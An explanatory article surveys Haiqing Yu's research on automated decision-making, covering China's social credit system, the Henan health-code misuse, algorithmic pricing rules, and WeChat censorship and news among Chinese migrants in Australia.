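# Haiqing Yu on automated decision-making in China, Asia and Australia

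## Who Haiqing Yu is and what her research programme covers

Haiqing Yu is a professor of media and communication at RMIT University in Melbourne. She studies Chinese digital media and the people who use them, in China and abroad. Since the early 2020s she has extended that work to automated decision-making (ADM), the use of rules, data or algorithms to make, or help make, decisions about people. Examples include a tax office calculating bills by computer, a shopping platform quoting two customers different prices for the same item, and China's health code, the app-based rating that governed people's movement during the COVID-19 pandemic. Yu also helps to lead research at ADM+S, an Australian national research centre whose full name is the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society. She does much of her work with co-authors there and elsewhere.

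### From the Chinese internet to automated decisions

Before RMIT, Yu worked at the University of New South Wales, which *Digital/Social Media and the Chinese Community in Australia*, by Sun and Yu, lists as her affiliation. She described how her interests developed in Digital Asia Hub's *Interview with Haiqing Yu*, shortly before a February 2023 conference she organised on ADM and Chinese societies. She said her subject had grown from the internet in China to digital media in "global China". This includes Chinese companies and platforms expanding overseas, as well as migrants, investors, engineers and workers, whose ties to the People's Republic may be close or deliberately loose. Yu wanted researchers to trace influence outwards from China and also back towards it from overseas Chinese communities, such as those in Southeast Asia.

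Yu told the interviewer that a fellowship to study the social credit system, a set of Chinese schemes that record whether people and firms meet their obligations, had let her move from social media into "the broader field of ADM and society". She also kept working on her older subjects. In 2023 alone, according to an earlier version of RMIT University's *Professor Haiqing Yu*, she published with different co-authors on older people's use of WeChat in Wuhan households, homeless food-delivery riders during Shanghai's lockdown, and a scandal over the health code in Henan province. The first two are about how people live with a phone and an app, an interest she also brought to automated systems.

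Yu joins groups on the platforms she studies and is open about who she is. She said she would only write about platforms she had used for a long time or come to know from the inside. She also said that getting her university's ethics approval to interview people over WeChat had been a headache, and that she found people in China more suspicious of strangers than they had been in the early 2000s. As a result, she worried about the validity and quality of her data. Such distrust limits research into everyday experience, since people who distrust an interviewer may say least about the systems that govern them.

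### ADM+S and the funded projects

The Australian Research Council (ARC), a national agency, funds ADM+S. RMIT hosts the centre, which has nodes at eight other Australian universities and brings together people from law, computer science, anthropology and other fields. The official grant record, the ARC's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* (2019), gives the funding term as 27 August 2020 to 26 August 2027. The ADM+S home page gives 2020 to 2026, the term the ARC first approved. The later end date is more reliable, because the term was changed after approval and ADM+S dates its current round of projects 2024 to 2027. The grant is A$31.8 million in the official record. A July 2021 variation, in the ARC's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* (2021), puts it at just under A$35 million.

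Yu began at the centre as an associate investigator. On 1 December 2022, Dela Cruz (2022) announced her promotion to chief investigator in *Prof Haiqing Yu appointed to Chief Investigator at ADM+S*. The promotion brought her into two of the centre's four research programmes, People and Data. People covers those who design and use automated systems and those whose lives the systems affect, while Data covers the information the systems need to make predictions. The other two programmes are Machines and Institutions. Yu also took a leading role in mentoring research students and early-career researchers.

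Four projects make up most of her funded research since 2018.

| Project | Term | Leader and base | Yu's role | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-language digital/social media in Australia (DP180100663) | April 2018 to November 2023 | Wanning Sun, University of Technology Sydney | Chief investigator | A$349,642 |
| The Social Credit System and Everyday Life in China | August 2021 to August 2025 | Yu, RMIT | Future Fellow | A$1,127,500 |
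| Digital Transaction Platforms in Asia | September 2022 to September 2026 | Adrian Athique, University of Queensland | Chief investigator | A$492,708 |
| Language and Cultural Diversity in ADM | Active | Yu and Heather Horst, ADM+S | Co-leader | Project within ADM+S |

The oldest of these began because China's rise had made many people anxious that Beijing might use migrant media to influence other countries. The Australian Research Council's *Chinese-language digital/social media in Australia* (2018) gives the aim as a more accurate assessment of that influence. The team examined what migrants from mainland China produce, read and share. Sun, a media scholar, led the project, according to Inside Story's *Wanning Sun*. The ARC had planned for it to finish in 2020, but the grant ran almost three years longer. The project supplied the data for a series of five briefs, the last of which UTS:ACRI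 (2021), an institute for Australia-China relations, published in November 2021. It also supported the book *Digital Transnationalism* (2023), according to UTS:ACRI's *Digital Chinese-language media in Australia*.

Yu's Future Fellowship is an Australian Research Council (ARC) award to an individual, and the only one of the four she held alone. The ARC's *The Social Credit System and Everyday Life in China* (2021) describes a study of how individuals, families and communities experience social credit, intended to inform policy on ADM in "both Western and non-Western societies". The money was for fieldwork on daily life, a kind of research she had described as getting harder.

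Yu's research also covers digital payments. In the Digital Transaction Platforms in Asia project, researchers set out to explain the rapid shift to digital payment in eight countries, including India, Indonesia, China and Vietnam, according to the Australian Research Council's *Digital Transaction Platforms in Asia* (2022). Monash University's *Digital Transaction Platforms in Asia* lists Athique as the lead and Yu as one of three other chief investigators. The grant ended on 22 September 2026.

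Yu co-leads the Language and Cultural Diversity project with Horst, of Western Sydney University. They ask whose languages and cultures automated systems in the Asia-Pacific recognise. ADM+S's *Language and Cultural Diversity in ADM* lists more than twenty researchers, including Athique. It also lists the Digital Asia Hub, the Hong Kong organisation that interviewed Yu, as a partner. The interview is therefore friendly and best read as her statement of intent.

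As of December 2026, Yu is still a professor in RMIT's School of Media and Communication. Her fellowship has ended, though Leiden Asia Centre's page *Haiqing Yu* still lists her fellowship title. She and Florian Schneider edit the Dutch centre's *Voices of Asia* project. The newest student projects listed under her supervision on RMIT University's current *Professor Haiqing Yu* page are dated May and July 2026. One is about AI and feminist storytelling in Vietnamese short-video advertising, and the other is about the social media strategy of Indonesia's statistics agency.

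### What counts as automated

On the ADM+S home page, the centre's director, Julian Thomas, describes automation as increasingly a matter of "computers making decisions". Yu uses the word more broadly. She and Rogier Creemers, a Leiden University scholar of Chinese technology policy, explain their usage in the opening chapter of a book they edited, *Automating Governance and Data-Driven Scoring in China*. They cite a scale by the Danish researcher Ulrik Roehl (also spelled Røhl), which is the best available tool for seeing how broad their usage is.

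Røhl (2022) built the scale in *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration* for the legally binding decisions that public bodies make about a particular person or firm, such as granting a benefit or refusing a building permit. It has six types, based on how far the software's output, rather than an official's judgement, determines the result.

- A, minimal automation: an official does nearly everything, with simple tools such as word processing.
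- B, acquisition and presentation of data: software gathers records on the case and displays them, and the official does the rest.
- C, suggested procedural steps: software also proposes what to do next. A Danish child-protection system called DUBU leads officials through the assessment of a child's needs but does not propose an intervention.
- D, supported decisions: software proposes a decision, or a short list of them. In the administration of US disability benefits, two systems pick out claims that look easy to grant, and an official reviews the suggestion.
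- E, automated decisions: software decides without an official, by fixed and explicit rules.
- F, autonomous decisions: software decides without an official, by patterns that it has drawn from data, which can go on changing and which nobody has written out.

Røhl's table labels type A "no automation". Types B to D are semi-automated, and E and F are fully automated. Røhl counts a machine-learning system as E rather than F if the model learns its rules from old cases and people then check those rules and fix them before use.

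Røhl also classifies an office by what it does in practice rather than what the software's designers intended. If officials are supposed to review each suggested decision but approve them all unread, he would put the office at E, even though it is at D on paper. A single system can also occupy several places. Roehl and Crompvoets (2025), in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, examined four areas of Danish administration. In three of them (illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation), software makes 70 to 80 per cent of decisions alone and hands the complicated cases to an official with a suggested next step, although the authorities were still introducing two of the three systems.

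When a clerk types records of unpaid fines into a government database by hand, the typing itself decides nothing. Its place on the scale depends on what happens afterwards, even though the work looks like type A, with the computer as a filing cabinet. If an official later calls up the record and weighs it before renewing a licence, the renewal is type B. If software refuses the licence to everyone with an unpaid fine, the refusal is type E, even though a person typed in every fact behind it.

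A pricing algorithm that sets each shopper's price without an employee's approval belongs at the other end. It is type E if engineers fixed the rules and type F if the algorithm keeps revising them as it learns from shoppers' behaviour. These types fit pricing only loosely, because a price is not a legal ruling and the company's staff have to stand in for civil servants. The difference matters most for type F. Røhl suspects that the duty to give reasons for official decisions may keep that type rare in government, but shops do not usually give reasons for their prices.

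Yu and Creemers count systems without sophisticated digital tools as automation. They point out that parts of the social credit system still depend on traditional bureaucratic data entry, with help from Weixin, the mainland Chinese version of WeChat. Their term also covers the price algorithms of e-commerce platforms, which Yu and Xuanzi Xu discuss in a later chapter.

This approach has the advantage of including partly digital systems. A false record that leads to someone losing a licence does the same harm whether a clerk or a sensor supplied it. Yu and Creemers, drawing on work by the China scholar Børge Bakken, describe local officials so overloaded with data entry that they fake records to meet their targets. A researcher who studied only types E and F would see the resulting list or score but miss how the bad data got in.

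But with so broad a usage, readers can't tell from the word "automated" what the machine did. It might have made the decision, suggested it or only stored the file, and each case needs a different remedy. A clerk's false entry calls for a correction and perhaps discipline, while a bad rule at type E has to be rewritten and will have harmed everyone it applied to. The broad usage also makes automated decisions harder to count. Røhl cites Sweden's National Audit Office, which estimated that 13 agencies made 137 million automated decisions in 2019, 121 million of them fully automated. On Yu and Creemers's usage, the total could include almost any decision that passed through an office with a database, so it would mean little.

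Yu and Creemers use "automation" inconsistently in their own chapter. In a book about automating governance, they write that automation "is not implemented at the local and grassroots levels", which can be true only if the word has a narrower meaning there than in the title. They present their broad usage as following from Roehl's warning against treating technology apart from its users and setting, but it does not have to. Roehl had the same concern with context and developed finer categories, because he wanted to record how officials and software share a decision in a given office. Yu and Creemers could keep every case they want to study and still label each with the letter of its category.

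## How China automates governance, and what social credit is

Yu and Creemers accept that surveillance in China is pervasive but deny that it gives the state total control. Near the end of their argument, they remark that automation stops short of the grassroots. Their chapter is the first in *Automating Governance in China?* (2025), a book by scholars from six countries with case studies of courts, facial recognition, city points schemes and online prices. Much of the argument concerns the social credit system, which does not give every citizen a single national score, though many people abroad imagine it does.

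### The argument against total control

Yu and Creemers think no other government is trying as hard to automate its society. China's State Council issued a plan for big data in 2015 and one for AI in 2017, and a separate blueprint for digitising government services accompanied the 2021 to 2025 planning cycle. Since the 1980s the Communist Party has combined Marxism, which holds that history follows a path science can predict, with ideas from cybernetics and systems theory. This thinking underlies the plans, and it implies that more data and better analysis should produce better policy. Leaders also hope automation will reduce corruption by leaving local officials with less discretion.

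China also sorted its people long before it had computers. Imperial dynasties registered households to tax them, conscript them and allot them land. The People's Republic continued the practice with *hukou*, a household registration system that ties each person to a place. Under Mao, officials used it to control where people moved and what resources they received. Later governments loosened the limits on movement, and Shenzhen now uses a points system to decide which migrants get local rights and services. Yu and Creemers connect this history to citizen scoring, which is governments' use of data analytics to categorise, assess and predict the behaviour of individuals and populations. The connection is weaker than they suggest, since many states have kept registers of addresses, and keeping one does not involve predicting behaviour.

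Yu and Creemers criticise researchers who start from China's type of regime, because they look for the state pressing on society and overestimate how centralised and coordinated that state is. The Party has more members than Germany has citizens, local officials must turn its directives into something workable, and many national policies start as local trials. Yu and Creemers do not abandon this approach, however, and say that their own book also looks at China through authoritarian governance.

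Besides the faked records, Yu and Creemers point to tools that do not work as intended in local practice. Even the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a huge policing database, needs "grid" workers, who each cover a small patch of a neighbourhood, to type in information by hand. Yu and Creemers conclude that ubiquitous surveillance "does not equal total control".

That conclusion follows, but it is modest. It rules out an exaggerated picture of total control without establishing how much control the state has, or over whom. A state that falls far short of total control can still ruin a particular person's life. Human labour is also not always a weakness in surveillance, because a grid worker who knocks on doors may learn things that no camera records.

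### What social credit consists of

In *The social credit system as method* (East Asia Forum, 2023), Yu traces social credit to the 1990s, when the People's Bank of China set up the country's first bank-credit registry. In 2014 the State Council published a plan to extend the idea from bank credit to "trustworthiness" in general by 2020. The resulting system has several parts, which are run by different operators and have very different consequences.

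| Part | Who runs it | What it covers | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial credit records | People's Bank of China | Loans, payments, some court defaults | Lenders consult a credit report |
| Blacklists | Courts, ministries and local governments | Ignored court orders; serious breaches of tax, safety, environmental and other rules | Public naming, travel bans, loss of access to some jobs, contracts and subsidies |
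| Red lists | Ministries and local governments | Good compliance records, volunteering, large donations to relieve poverty | Faster paperwork, advantages in public services |
| City points schemes | City governments | Local conduct, such as traffic offences or rubbish sorting | Mostly small perks |

The blacklists matter most, and Cheung and Chen (2021) explain how they work in *From Datafication to Data State*. Suppose a court orders a man to repay a debt and he does not. The court publishes his name and identity number on its list of defaulters and sends the list to other agencies. Those agencies check it against their own records and apply penalties they had already agreed to in a memorandum with the court. He can no longer fly or take a high-speed train. National authorities had issued more than fifty such memoranda by October 2020, each for a different industry or area of regulation.

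Few people are on the blacklists. In *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, the Berlin think tank MERICS counted just over 700,000 blacklisted people and companies in 28 model cities, about 0.5 per cent of the cities' combined population. Between 70 and 90 per cent of the listings were for defying a court judgment.

The points schemes come closest to the popular idea of social credit, but they are local and most residents ignore them. At least 21 cities had one in May 2019, according to Cheung and Chen. In 2010, Suining county in Jiangsu province tried penalising low scores, and residents resisted. Most later schemes offer modest rewards for high scores and rarely spell out punishments for low ones. MERICS compares them to airline loyalty programmes. About 5 per cent of residents had activated an account in Xiamen, 1.5 per cent in Wuhu and 15 per cent in Hangzhou. MERICS attributes the belief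 in a national score partly to Sesame Credit, a commercial rating by the Alibaba group that many people mistake for the government's system.

In her dissertation, *Credit for compliance*, the political scientist Haemin Jee tested whether social credit has any effect. She used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change over time in pilot cities with the change in similar cities without a pilot. Pilot cities implemented and enforced the law better, but had no greater political oversight. According to the Stanford King Center's *Regulation and Control without Rule of Law*, Jee therefore sees social credit more as a substitute for weak rule of law than as a tool of pure social control. Her chapter in Yu and Creemers's book examines how local implementation varies, including which violations each city punishes severely and who contributes names to the blacklists.

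Jee assumes that both groups of cities would have changed at the same pace without the pilots. If the government chose cities that were already improving, the effect would look larger than it was. Still, Jee's study is the best evidence for Yu and Creemers's description of social credit as mainly a financial and compliance tool. It fits less well with their emphasis on tools that fail, since this fairly low-tech tool seems to work.

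### From choice to method

Yu's view of social credit has changed. In *Social Credit*, an essay published in Pearls and Irritations around 2019, she described a system that "uses algorithms to allocate credit scores" to individuals, businesses and government bodies, and that would reportedly go nationwide from 2020. She mainly disputed the idea that it was totalitarian. She wrote that most people in China found the system acceptable, although they cared about privacy and could not refuse the state or the platforms.

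Yu supported this with a story collected in Beijing in July 2019. The managers of a housing compound made its main gate entrance-only and planned to enforce the rule with facial-recognition cameras. Residents organised in a WeChat group and made anonymous calls to the local government. A week later the security manager agreed to turn off the cameras but keep the one-way sign. The story is decent evidence that residents can bargain over how a gate is run, but it offers little evidence about social credit, because the dispute involved no list or score.

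By 2022 Yu no longer described social credit as a system that gave everyone a score. In *Living in the era of codes* (2022), she wrote that the central government had no single system for rating each person, and that social credit was a decentralised collection of ratings, projects and apps. In early 2023 she told Digital Asia Hub that she saw it as a "method" of government and "not a system". She linked this to governmentality, the ways of thinking and techniques that authorities use to shape how people conduct themselves.

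Yu wrote in her East Asia Forum article that the central government sets a vague goal, such as trustworthiness, and encourages local governments to experiment. Officials try out rewards and penalties, see how the public reacts, and tone down what people will not accept. Because the goal is vague, they can also use the same tools for new purposes, as they did during the pandemic. She identified two tracks, *zhengxin*, which is financial creditworthiness, and *xinyong*, the more controversial attempt to govern social and moral conduct, including how people treat their elderly parents.

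Zhang (2020), in *Governing (through) trustworthiness*, had already applied governmentality to social credit and described it as a mixture of regulations, policies and programmes. Yu puts more emphasis on experiment. MERICS, without using the theory, also calls social credit a "system of systems", so the descriptive half of Yu's thesis is secure. The other half, that the looseness is a way of governing, is harder to test, because a failed pilot can be counted as an experiment and a pilot that spreads can be counted as proof that the method works. The looseness could also be unintended, since MERICS counts 47 institutions involved in shaping social credit, some with conflicting aims, and so many institutions could produce a vague policy without anyone planning it.

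Yu has kept the thesis and given communication a larger place in it. Her September 2024 talk at Peking University HSBC Business School, *The Social Credit System as Method*, was subtitled "Communication and Technological Imaginary of Digital China". Her chapter in *The Sage Handbook of Chinese Digital Media and Communication* (2026) is called "Communication politics and the social credit system".

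### Punishment, and surveillance elsewhere

Cheung and Chen are much more worried than Yu. They warn that China could become a "data state", in which the government monitors, evaluates and controls people through data and leaves them little room to defend their autonomy. They predict this would happen if the state fully combined the financial, regulatory and moral functions of social credit and connected them to its other data-driven programmes.

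Yu's account answers the prediction well, because integration was still limited. MERICS reports that only 10 to 25 per cent of the records in various sectoral blacklist databases effectively reached the central ones. Some model cities uploaded their data as spreadsheets or even images. In December 2020 the State Council said it wanted to keep some local flexibility.

In 2025 Yu and Creemers still described social credit as largely confined to finance and compliance, and wrote that earlier attempts to build it into everyday life had failed, often after public protest. City-level evaluation remains important, however. Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, describe cities as evaluating individuals and enterprises while being evaluated themselves. A draft national law of November 2022 was supposed to reduce the vagueness, but Yu judged that it put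 unifying the existing rules ahead of clarifying them.

Cheung and Chen also criticize how the system works now, which Yu discusses much less. Once one authority has blacklisted someone, the others do not investigate the facts again and check only whether their rules attach a punishment to the label. A person may make the original listing, but the penalties that follow come close to type E on Røhl's scale, where software decides by fixed rules. The label does not distinguish a debtor who will not pay from one who cannot. Someone who owes an administrative fine can receive the same travel ban as someone who defied a court, even though an agency may have imposed the fine without an adversarial hearing. MERICS found a case in which a debt of about 600 yuan led to the same blacklist as defaults on billion-yuan loans.

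One list and a few agencies that act on it are enough for all of this to happen, even without a data state. Fragmentation can make it worse, because a person may be safe in one city and blacklisted for the same conduct in another. In a *China Youth Daily* survey cited by MERICS, 83.9 per cent of respondents feared being on a blacklist without knowing it.

Yu's two tracks also make the blacklists look milder than they are. She places them under *zhengxin*, which she calls broadly comparable to Western credit rating. Cheung and Chen separate the central bank's credit reports from the blacklists, which is better because a poor credit rating makes a loan expensive, while a blacklist can keep someone off a train. Yu also calls participation in social credit voluntary, but that is true only of the points schemes. Even there, she notes, employers such as schools and hospitals pressure their staff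 to join.

MERICS agrees that social credit is poorly digitised and fairly limited, and for that reason thinks people worried about surveillance should look at police programmes instead. Programmes such as Skynet, Sharp Eyes and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang are more invasive, more secretive and less bound by law. Yu and Creemers do discuss the Xinjiang platform, and their book has a chapter by Ausma Bernot on the policing of LGBTQIA+ activists. But the finding that social credit is messy is no reason to worry less about the police systems, which MERICS says have advanced rapidly despite being fragmented too.

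### The Henan health codes

The health code is a harder test of Yu and Creemers's argument than social credit, because it reached almost everyone. Tencent and Alibaba launched the first versions with local governments in February 2020. A green code allowed free movement, yellow meant seven days of isolation and red meant fourteen days of quarantine. Yu counted 33 or 34 subsystems, which drew on phone location, users' own reports and other data. Thornton writes in *Grid Meets Web* that local governments could change the rules behind the colours and add their own data. Officials in Suzhou had the software altered so that they could mark the city's 8 million migrant workers "provisionally safe" and easily withdraw that status.

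The system had gaps. In her 2022 article, Yu retold a story from her WeChat groups about a flight to Lhasa that had to divert to Chengdu, then a high-risk area. The captain advised passengers to leave their phones off so that the system would have no record of them there. They did, and landed in Lhasa with green codes. Other failures hurt people who had done nothing wrong. One bus driver made an old man get off because he had no code to show, although he had paid his fare.

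In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan province told customers that they had suspended withdrawals for "system maintenance". Depositors protested in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, in late May. From mid-June, people planning to join further protests found that their health codes had turned red for no medical reason. Some could not use public transport. Others reached Zhengzhou by train, scanned the code at the station exit and could not leave. 1,317 depositors reported such changes, some from as far away as Liaoning. The story spread online, and even the nationalist commentator Hu Xijin criticised the practice. The city's discipline inspectors removed the deputy secretary of its Political-Legal Committee and disciplined four other officials.

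In *Local Politics in the Age of Automated Decision-Making in China*, Yu and Zeuthen (2023) call the punishment of these officials "performative". They think the affair shows tension between central and local authorities, and an arbitrary system with no provision for protecting human rights. Yu and Creemers add that the officials faced Party discipline instead of criminal charges, and that they became scapegoats for a discriminatory system that the state and its partners had designed and promoted.

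The case supports their point about central coordination. Local officials misused the code, online anger exposed them, and higher authorities had reason to be embarrassed. It also shows the limits of control. Thornton reports that several thousand depositors still gathered outside the Zhengzhou branch of the central bank, where police and men in white shirts beat many of them.

But the Henan case also weakens the inference from disorganised local systems to limited control. The code did what the officials wanted, and they could immobilise more than a thousand people because control was local and nobody else had to approve the change. Thornton argues that the Party imposed its strictest social control since the Mao era by handing power down to neighbourhoods and giving them digital tools. If she is right, the control worked through decentralisation. Yu and Creemers can accept this, since they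 deny only that control was total, but it makes their conclusion less reassuring.

The health code went out of use after China gave up its zero-COVID policy in December 2022. Yu and Creemers note that the government never officially abolished it, and that it remains in people's phone apps.

### When shops do the sorting

Companies also sort people by their data. Yu and Xu's chapter is about the regulation of algorithmic price discrimination. This personalised pricing is known in Chinese as *shashu*, roughly "fleecing the regulars", because loyal customers often pay more. Han, Gao and Deng write in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination on Online Platforms and Antitrust Enforcement* that it became a hot topic in early 2018.

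Yu and Xu set out the laws and regulations on personalised pricing, including rules on e-commerce, personal information and monopolies. According to the Allard School of Law's *Between Transparency and Reasonableness*, these rules work in two ways. Some require platforms to be open about personalised offers and to provide an option that is not personalised. Others require the personalised price to be "reasonable". The second requirement is harder to apply, because a discount for new customers also means that regulars pay more, yet few people would want to ban it.

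Regulators have gone further since the book came out. Cheng's *China moves to rein in algorithmic pricing with new platform rules* reports that three agencies issued rules on 20 December about how pricing algorithms operate, whereas earlier enforcement had mainly punished violations after they occurred. Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026) reports that another set followed on 7 January 2026. The National Development and Reform Commission, one of the three agencies behind the December rules, also helps to lead social credit. It therefore promotes sorting citizens by trustworthiness while restricting the sorting of shoppers by what they will pay. This is consistent with Yu and Creemers's argument against treating state and business as a single system.

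### How far the fieldwork can be trusted

Yu's worry about the quality of her data matters most for her research on how people live with social credit, because that research depends on candid answers.

Her health code article shows how she works around the problem. She and two assistants in China went through the apps step by step on their own accounts. With the owners' permission, she compared twelve codes, ten of them from her WeChat groups, which included childhood friends, fellow alumni and Chinese colleagues. She also read tens of thousands of social media posts. For older people's views, she drew on 25 interviews the assistants had done in Wuhan and Chengdu for a related project.

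These methods are good for finding out what the apps did and how they differed between provinces, but weaker for finding out what people thought. Her WeChat contacts are not a cross-section of China, and she read only posts that censors had left up. Official documents would not solve this problem, because local officials often fake their records.

The same caution applies to the surveys Yu cites as evidence that most people supported the health code. In one, trust in the national government rose from 95 per cent in 2018 to 98 per cent in 2020. If people are as wary as Yu found, they are unlikely to share many of their doubts about the government with a stranger conducting a survey.

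## Chinese platforms in Australia

China's rules on what people may post also affect people in Australia, because many migrants still use WeChat, the messaging app they used at home. Yu has studied these users with Wanning Sun, who led the grant that paid for most of the work. They argue that Australia should not ban WeChat, and that its critics misunderstand the Chinese-language news businesses that publish on it. They have good evidence that people depend on the app, but weaker evidence that Beijing has little control over the news published on it.

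### One app, two sets of rules

Tencent runs WeChat and Weixin as linked versions of one app. In *Should WeChat be banned?*, published in Pearls and Irritations, Yu explains that the version depends on a user's phone number, not on where they live. Users who sign up with a Chinese mobile number get a Weixin account, and those with any other number get a WeChat account. Each version has its own terms on conduct and data. Weixin came out in 2011 and WeChat a year later. Many students and migrants who arrived in Australia after 2011 brought Weixin accounts with them, and some have since also opened a WeChat account. Earlier migrants mostly signed up with Australian numbers.

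Both kinds of user can join the same chat group but do not always see the same messages. Suppose a group in Melbourne includes a graduate who kept her Weixin account and an older neighbour who joined with an Australian number. In early June, around the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen killings, the neighbour posts the photograph of a man facing a column of tanks. The other WeChat users may see it while the graduate sees nothing. Yu calls this a shadow ban, and says Tencent may also suspend accounts over such posts. Because the graduate does not know the picture was posted, her neighbour may take her silence for indifference.

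Registering with an Australian number does not make messages private either. In 2020 the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto found that Tencent also analysed messages between accounts from outside China for politically sensitive content. Joske, Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *The influence environment*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), that once Tencent has flagged an image exchanged by two international users, it can block the same image when someone sends it to a Weixin user. Users in Australia may therefore be helping to censor people in China without knowing it.

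### How the news moved to subscription accounts

A WeChat subscription account lets its owner publish articles inside the app. Followers get a notification for each new article and can share it with friends and groups. Australia's larger Chinese-language digital outlets have used these accounts since 2013.

Nearly all of them registered in mainland China, which Joske and colleagues explain by the platform's rules. An account on the international version could post only four times a month, with up to eight articles each time. A Weixin account could post daily, but a person or company in China had to register it. Until 2018, Weixin users could not view international public accounts. A daily news business that wanted recent migrants as readers therefore had little choice but to register in China.

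The ten most popular news accounts for Australian readers in 2019 all had Chinese registrants. The most popular, Sydney Today, was registered to a company in Jiangxi province and had 34 million article views that year. Of the dozens of accounts ASPI examined, only that of the public broadcaster SBS appeared to be registered internationally. It averaged 578 views a day during a week in September 2020. The account of Scott Morrison, then prime minister, was registered to an unidentified man from Fujian, according to The Strategist's *Australia must protect its Chinese-language media*.

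An outlet with Australian owners, readers and advertisers therefore publishes under mainland rules. In the censorship process that Sun and Yu (2023) describe, software screens each article before publication and may reject it. After publication, users can report the article and human moderators can delete it. Sun and Yu call the whole process automated, although only the first stage runs without people. Yu also uses the term in this broad sense for social credit. Mainland law reserves original news reporting for outlets with a state permit, but overseas accounts can report local news and translate foreign stories that pass the filters.

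Some outlets have reduced their dependence on WeChat by building their own apps. Sun (2021) reports that Sydney Today's managers estimated that 60 per cent of readers used its app, while the other 40 per cent used WeChat or the outlet's websites. But leaving WeChat does not necessarily end the censorship. Joske and colleagues found that at least four articles mentioning Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, seemed to have disappeared from Sydney Today's own website.

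### What the surveys can show

Sun and Yu surveyed 646 Mandarin-speaking migrants from mainland China in September 2018 and 927 in February 2019. In the first survey, 92 per cent of the 623 people who answered the question opened WeChat hourly or at least several times a day. Over 60 per cent "always" used Chinese social media for news and information, while fewer than 18 per cent always used non-Chinese social media. Sun had earlier reported that 60.31 per cent named subscription accounts as their primary source, a narrower claim that may describe the same result. In the second survey, almost 79 per cent of 898 people got news about Australia from subscription accounts or Chinese-language websites. Many also followed English-language media.

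These were convenience samples, made up of whoever responded, and Sun and Yu recruited mainly through WeChat and Facebook. People who had given up WeChat were less likely to see the invitation, so the 92 per cent partly reflects the recruitment method. Recruiting more people the same way would not have fixed this. Over 85 per cent of participants had a degree, and the surveys did not cover migrants from Hong Kong, Taiwan or Southeast Asia. Yu overgeneralises when she applies the 92 per cent to "Chinese living in Australia" in her article against a ban.

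The surveys show that a large group of educated, mostly settled migrants relied heavily on WeChat but also read English-language news. This counts against the idea that WeChat's audience hears only from Beijing, though recruiting on Facebook may have favoured people who were comfortable outside Chinese media. The surveys cannot show what share of all Chinese Australians depend on WeChat, or whether reading its news changed anyone's mind.

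The Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, ran the 2021 follow-up. Sun and Yu cite it as confirming that the trend had hardly changed. It is useful support from a separate organisation, but it is now five years old.

The number of WeChat users in Australia is uncertain. Tencent told the Senate in 2020 that the app had about 690,000 daily users in Australia, a figure Yu repeats. Joske and colleagues point out that this count may omit people who downloaded the app in China, and that other reports give more than 3 million. Any users it omits would mostly be Weixin users, who face stricter censorship.

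### The case against a ban

In 2023 a Senate committee on foreign interference through social media considered whether Australia should ban WeChat. Slater (2023), in *WeChat 'worse than TikTok', US expert tells Senate hearing*, reported that Seth Kaplan, an American expert on fragile states, called for a ban and described the app as a direct tool of the Chinese Communist Party. Sun and Yu told the committee that a ban would do more harm than good.

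Much of their case is about family. China blocks WhatsApp and Facebook, so migrants cannot ask their parents to switch to them. Sun wrote in UTS:ACRI's *Australia may ban WeChat* that, because of pandemic quarantine, she had watched both her parents' funerals from Sydney over WeChat. She had earlier called the app a "lifeline" as an expert witness in the court case against Donald Trump's attempted American ban. Yu adds that a ban would further alienate people who already face anti-Chinese hostility, and would copy a practice of the government many of them had left.

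This is the best part of their argument, and it does not depend on the surveys. A woman whose elderly father uses only Weixin would lose contact with him if she left WeChat, however many other people were in her position. Having to stay on the platform also makes its censorship and monitoring hard to escape. But Yu also describes WeChat as one of many platforms that people can use more, less or not at all, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a lifeline.

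Sun and Yu also argue that the news accounts are mostly businesses chasing clicks. In a sample of 87 news and current affairs posts, 74 drew on English-language reports from Australian media. Editors usually combined several reports, added their own comments and wrote a sensational headline instead of translating word for word. In interviews, editors said they avoided criticising China because patriotic readers would complain, and avoided Australia–China relations because others would call them Party agents. Sun and Yu conclude that the outlets censor themselves to survive commercially, not out of loyalty to Beijing.

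They also credit WeChat with teaching new citizens about Australian politics. Between 2018 and 2022 they spent time in 45 Australian chat groups. Before the 2019 federal election they saw a few active members explain policies, repost English-language news and correct false claims. One of these "opinion leaders" was XY, a former Chinese civil servant with a small business in Sydney, who took part in a dozen political groups. *Who leads and brokers opinion on Australia's WeChat* (Yu and Sun, 2023) distinguishes such leaders from "opinion brokers", who mostly watch and occasionally share or translate something useful. People also used the app for practical help, as when 300 volunteers organised grocery deliveries to 600 isolating households early in the pandemic.

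XY is a mixed example of civic education because he was campaigning as well as teaching. He favoured Labor and posted press reports that made Morrison look bad. The fieldwork is good evidence that such discussion takes place under Chinese censorship, but not of how much the quieter members learned from it. Yu and Sun warn that the vocal minority does not represent the rest.

### The case from ASPI

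ASPI's researchers studied 24 Chinese-language media organisations and found evidence of Party ownership or financial support at four. Seventeen had attended a media forum run by the united front system, which the Party uses to cultivate allies outside its ranks. Twelve had executives who belonged to united front groups.

Sun thinks such links prove little. She proposes asking, in order, whether an outlet has links to the Chinese government, whether those links could let the Party dictate its content, whether the Party does dictate it, whether the content affects readers, and whether that effect harms Australia. She wrote in 2021 that most critics had not got past the first question. That is a fair reply to a list of conference guests, but some of ASPI's cases go further.

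- Managers at 3CW, a Melbourne radio station, instructed a popular host not to let callers say anything negative about the Chinese government. The station later cancelled the programme.
- Sydney Today translated reports of a police search of a politician's home in a foreign interference case, but left out paragraphs explaining why Australia had become concerned about such interference.
- Nan Hai Culture and Media Group ran WeSydney, the third most popular account, whose registrant was a company under the united front system. In 2019 the account encouraged readers to rally against supporters of democracy in Hong Kong.

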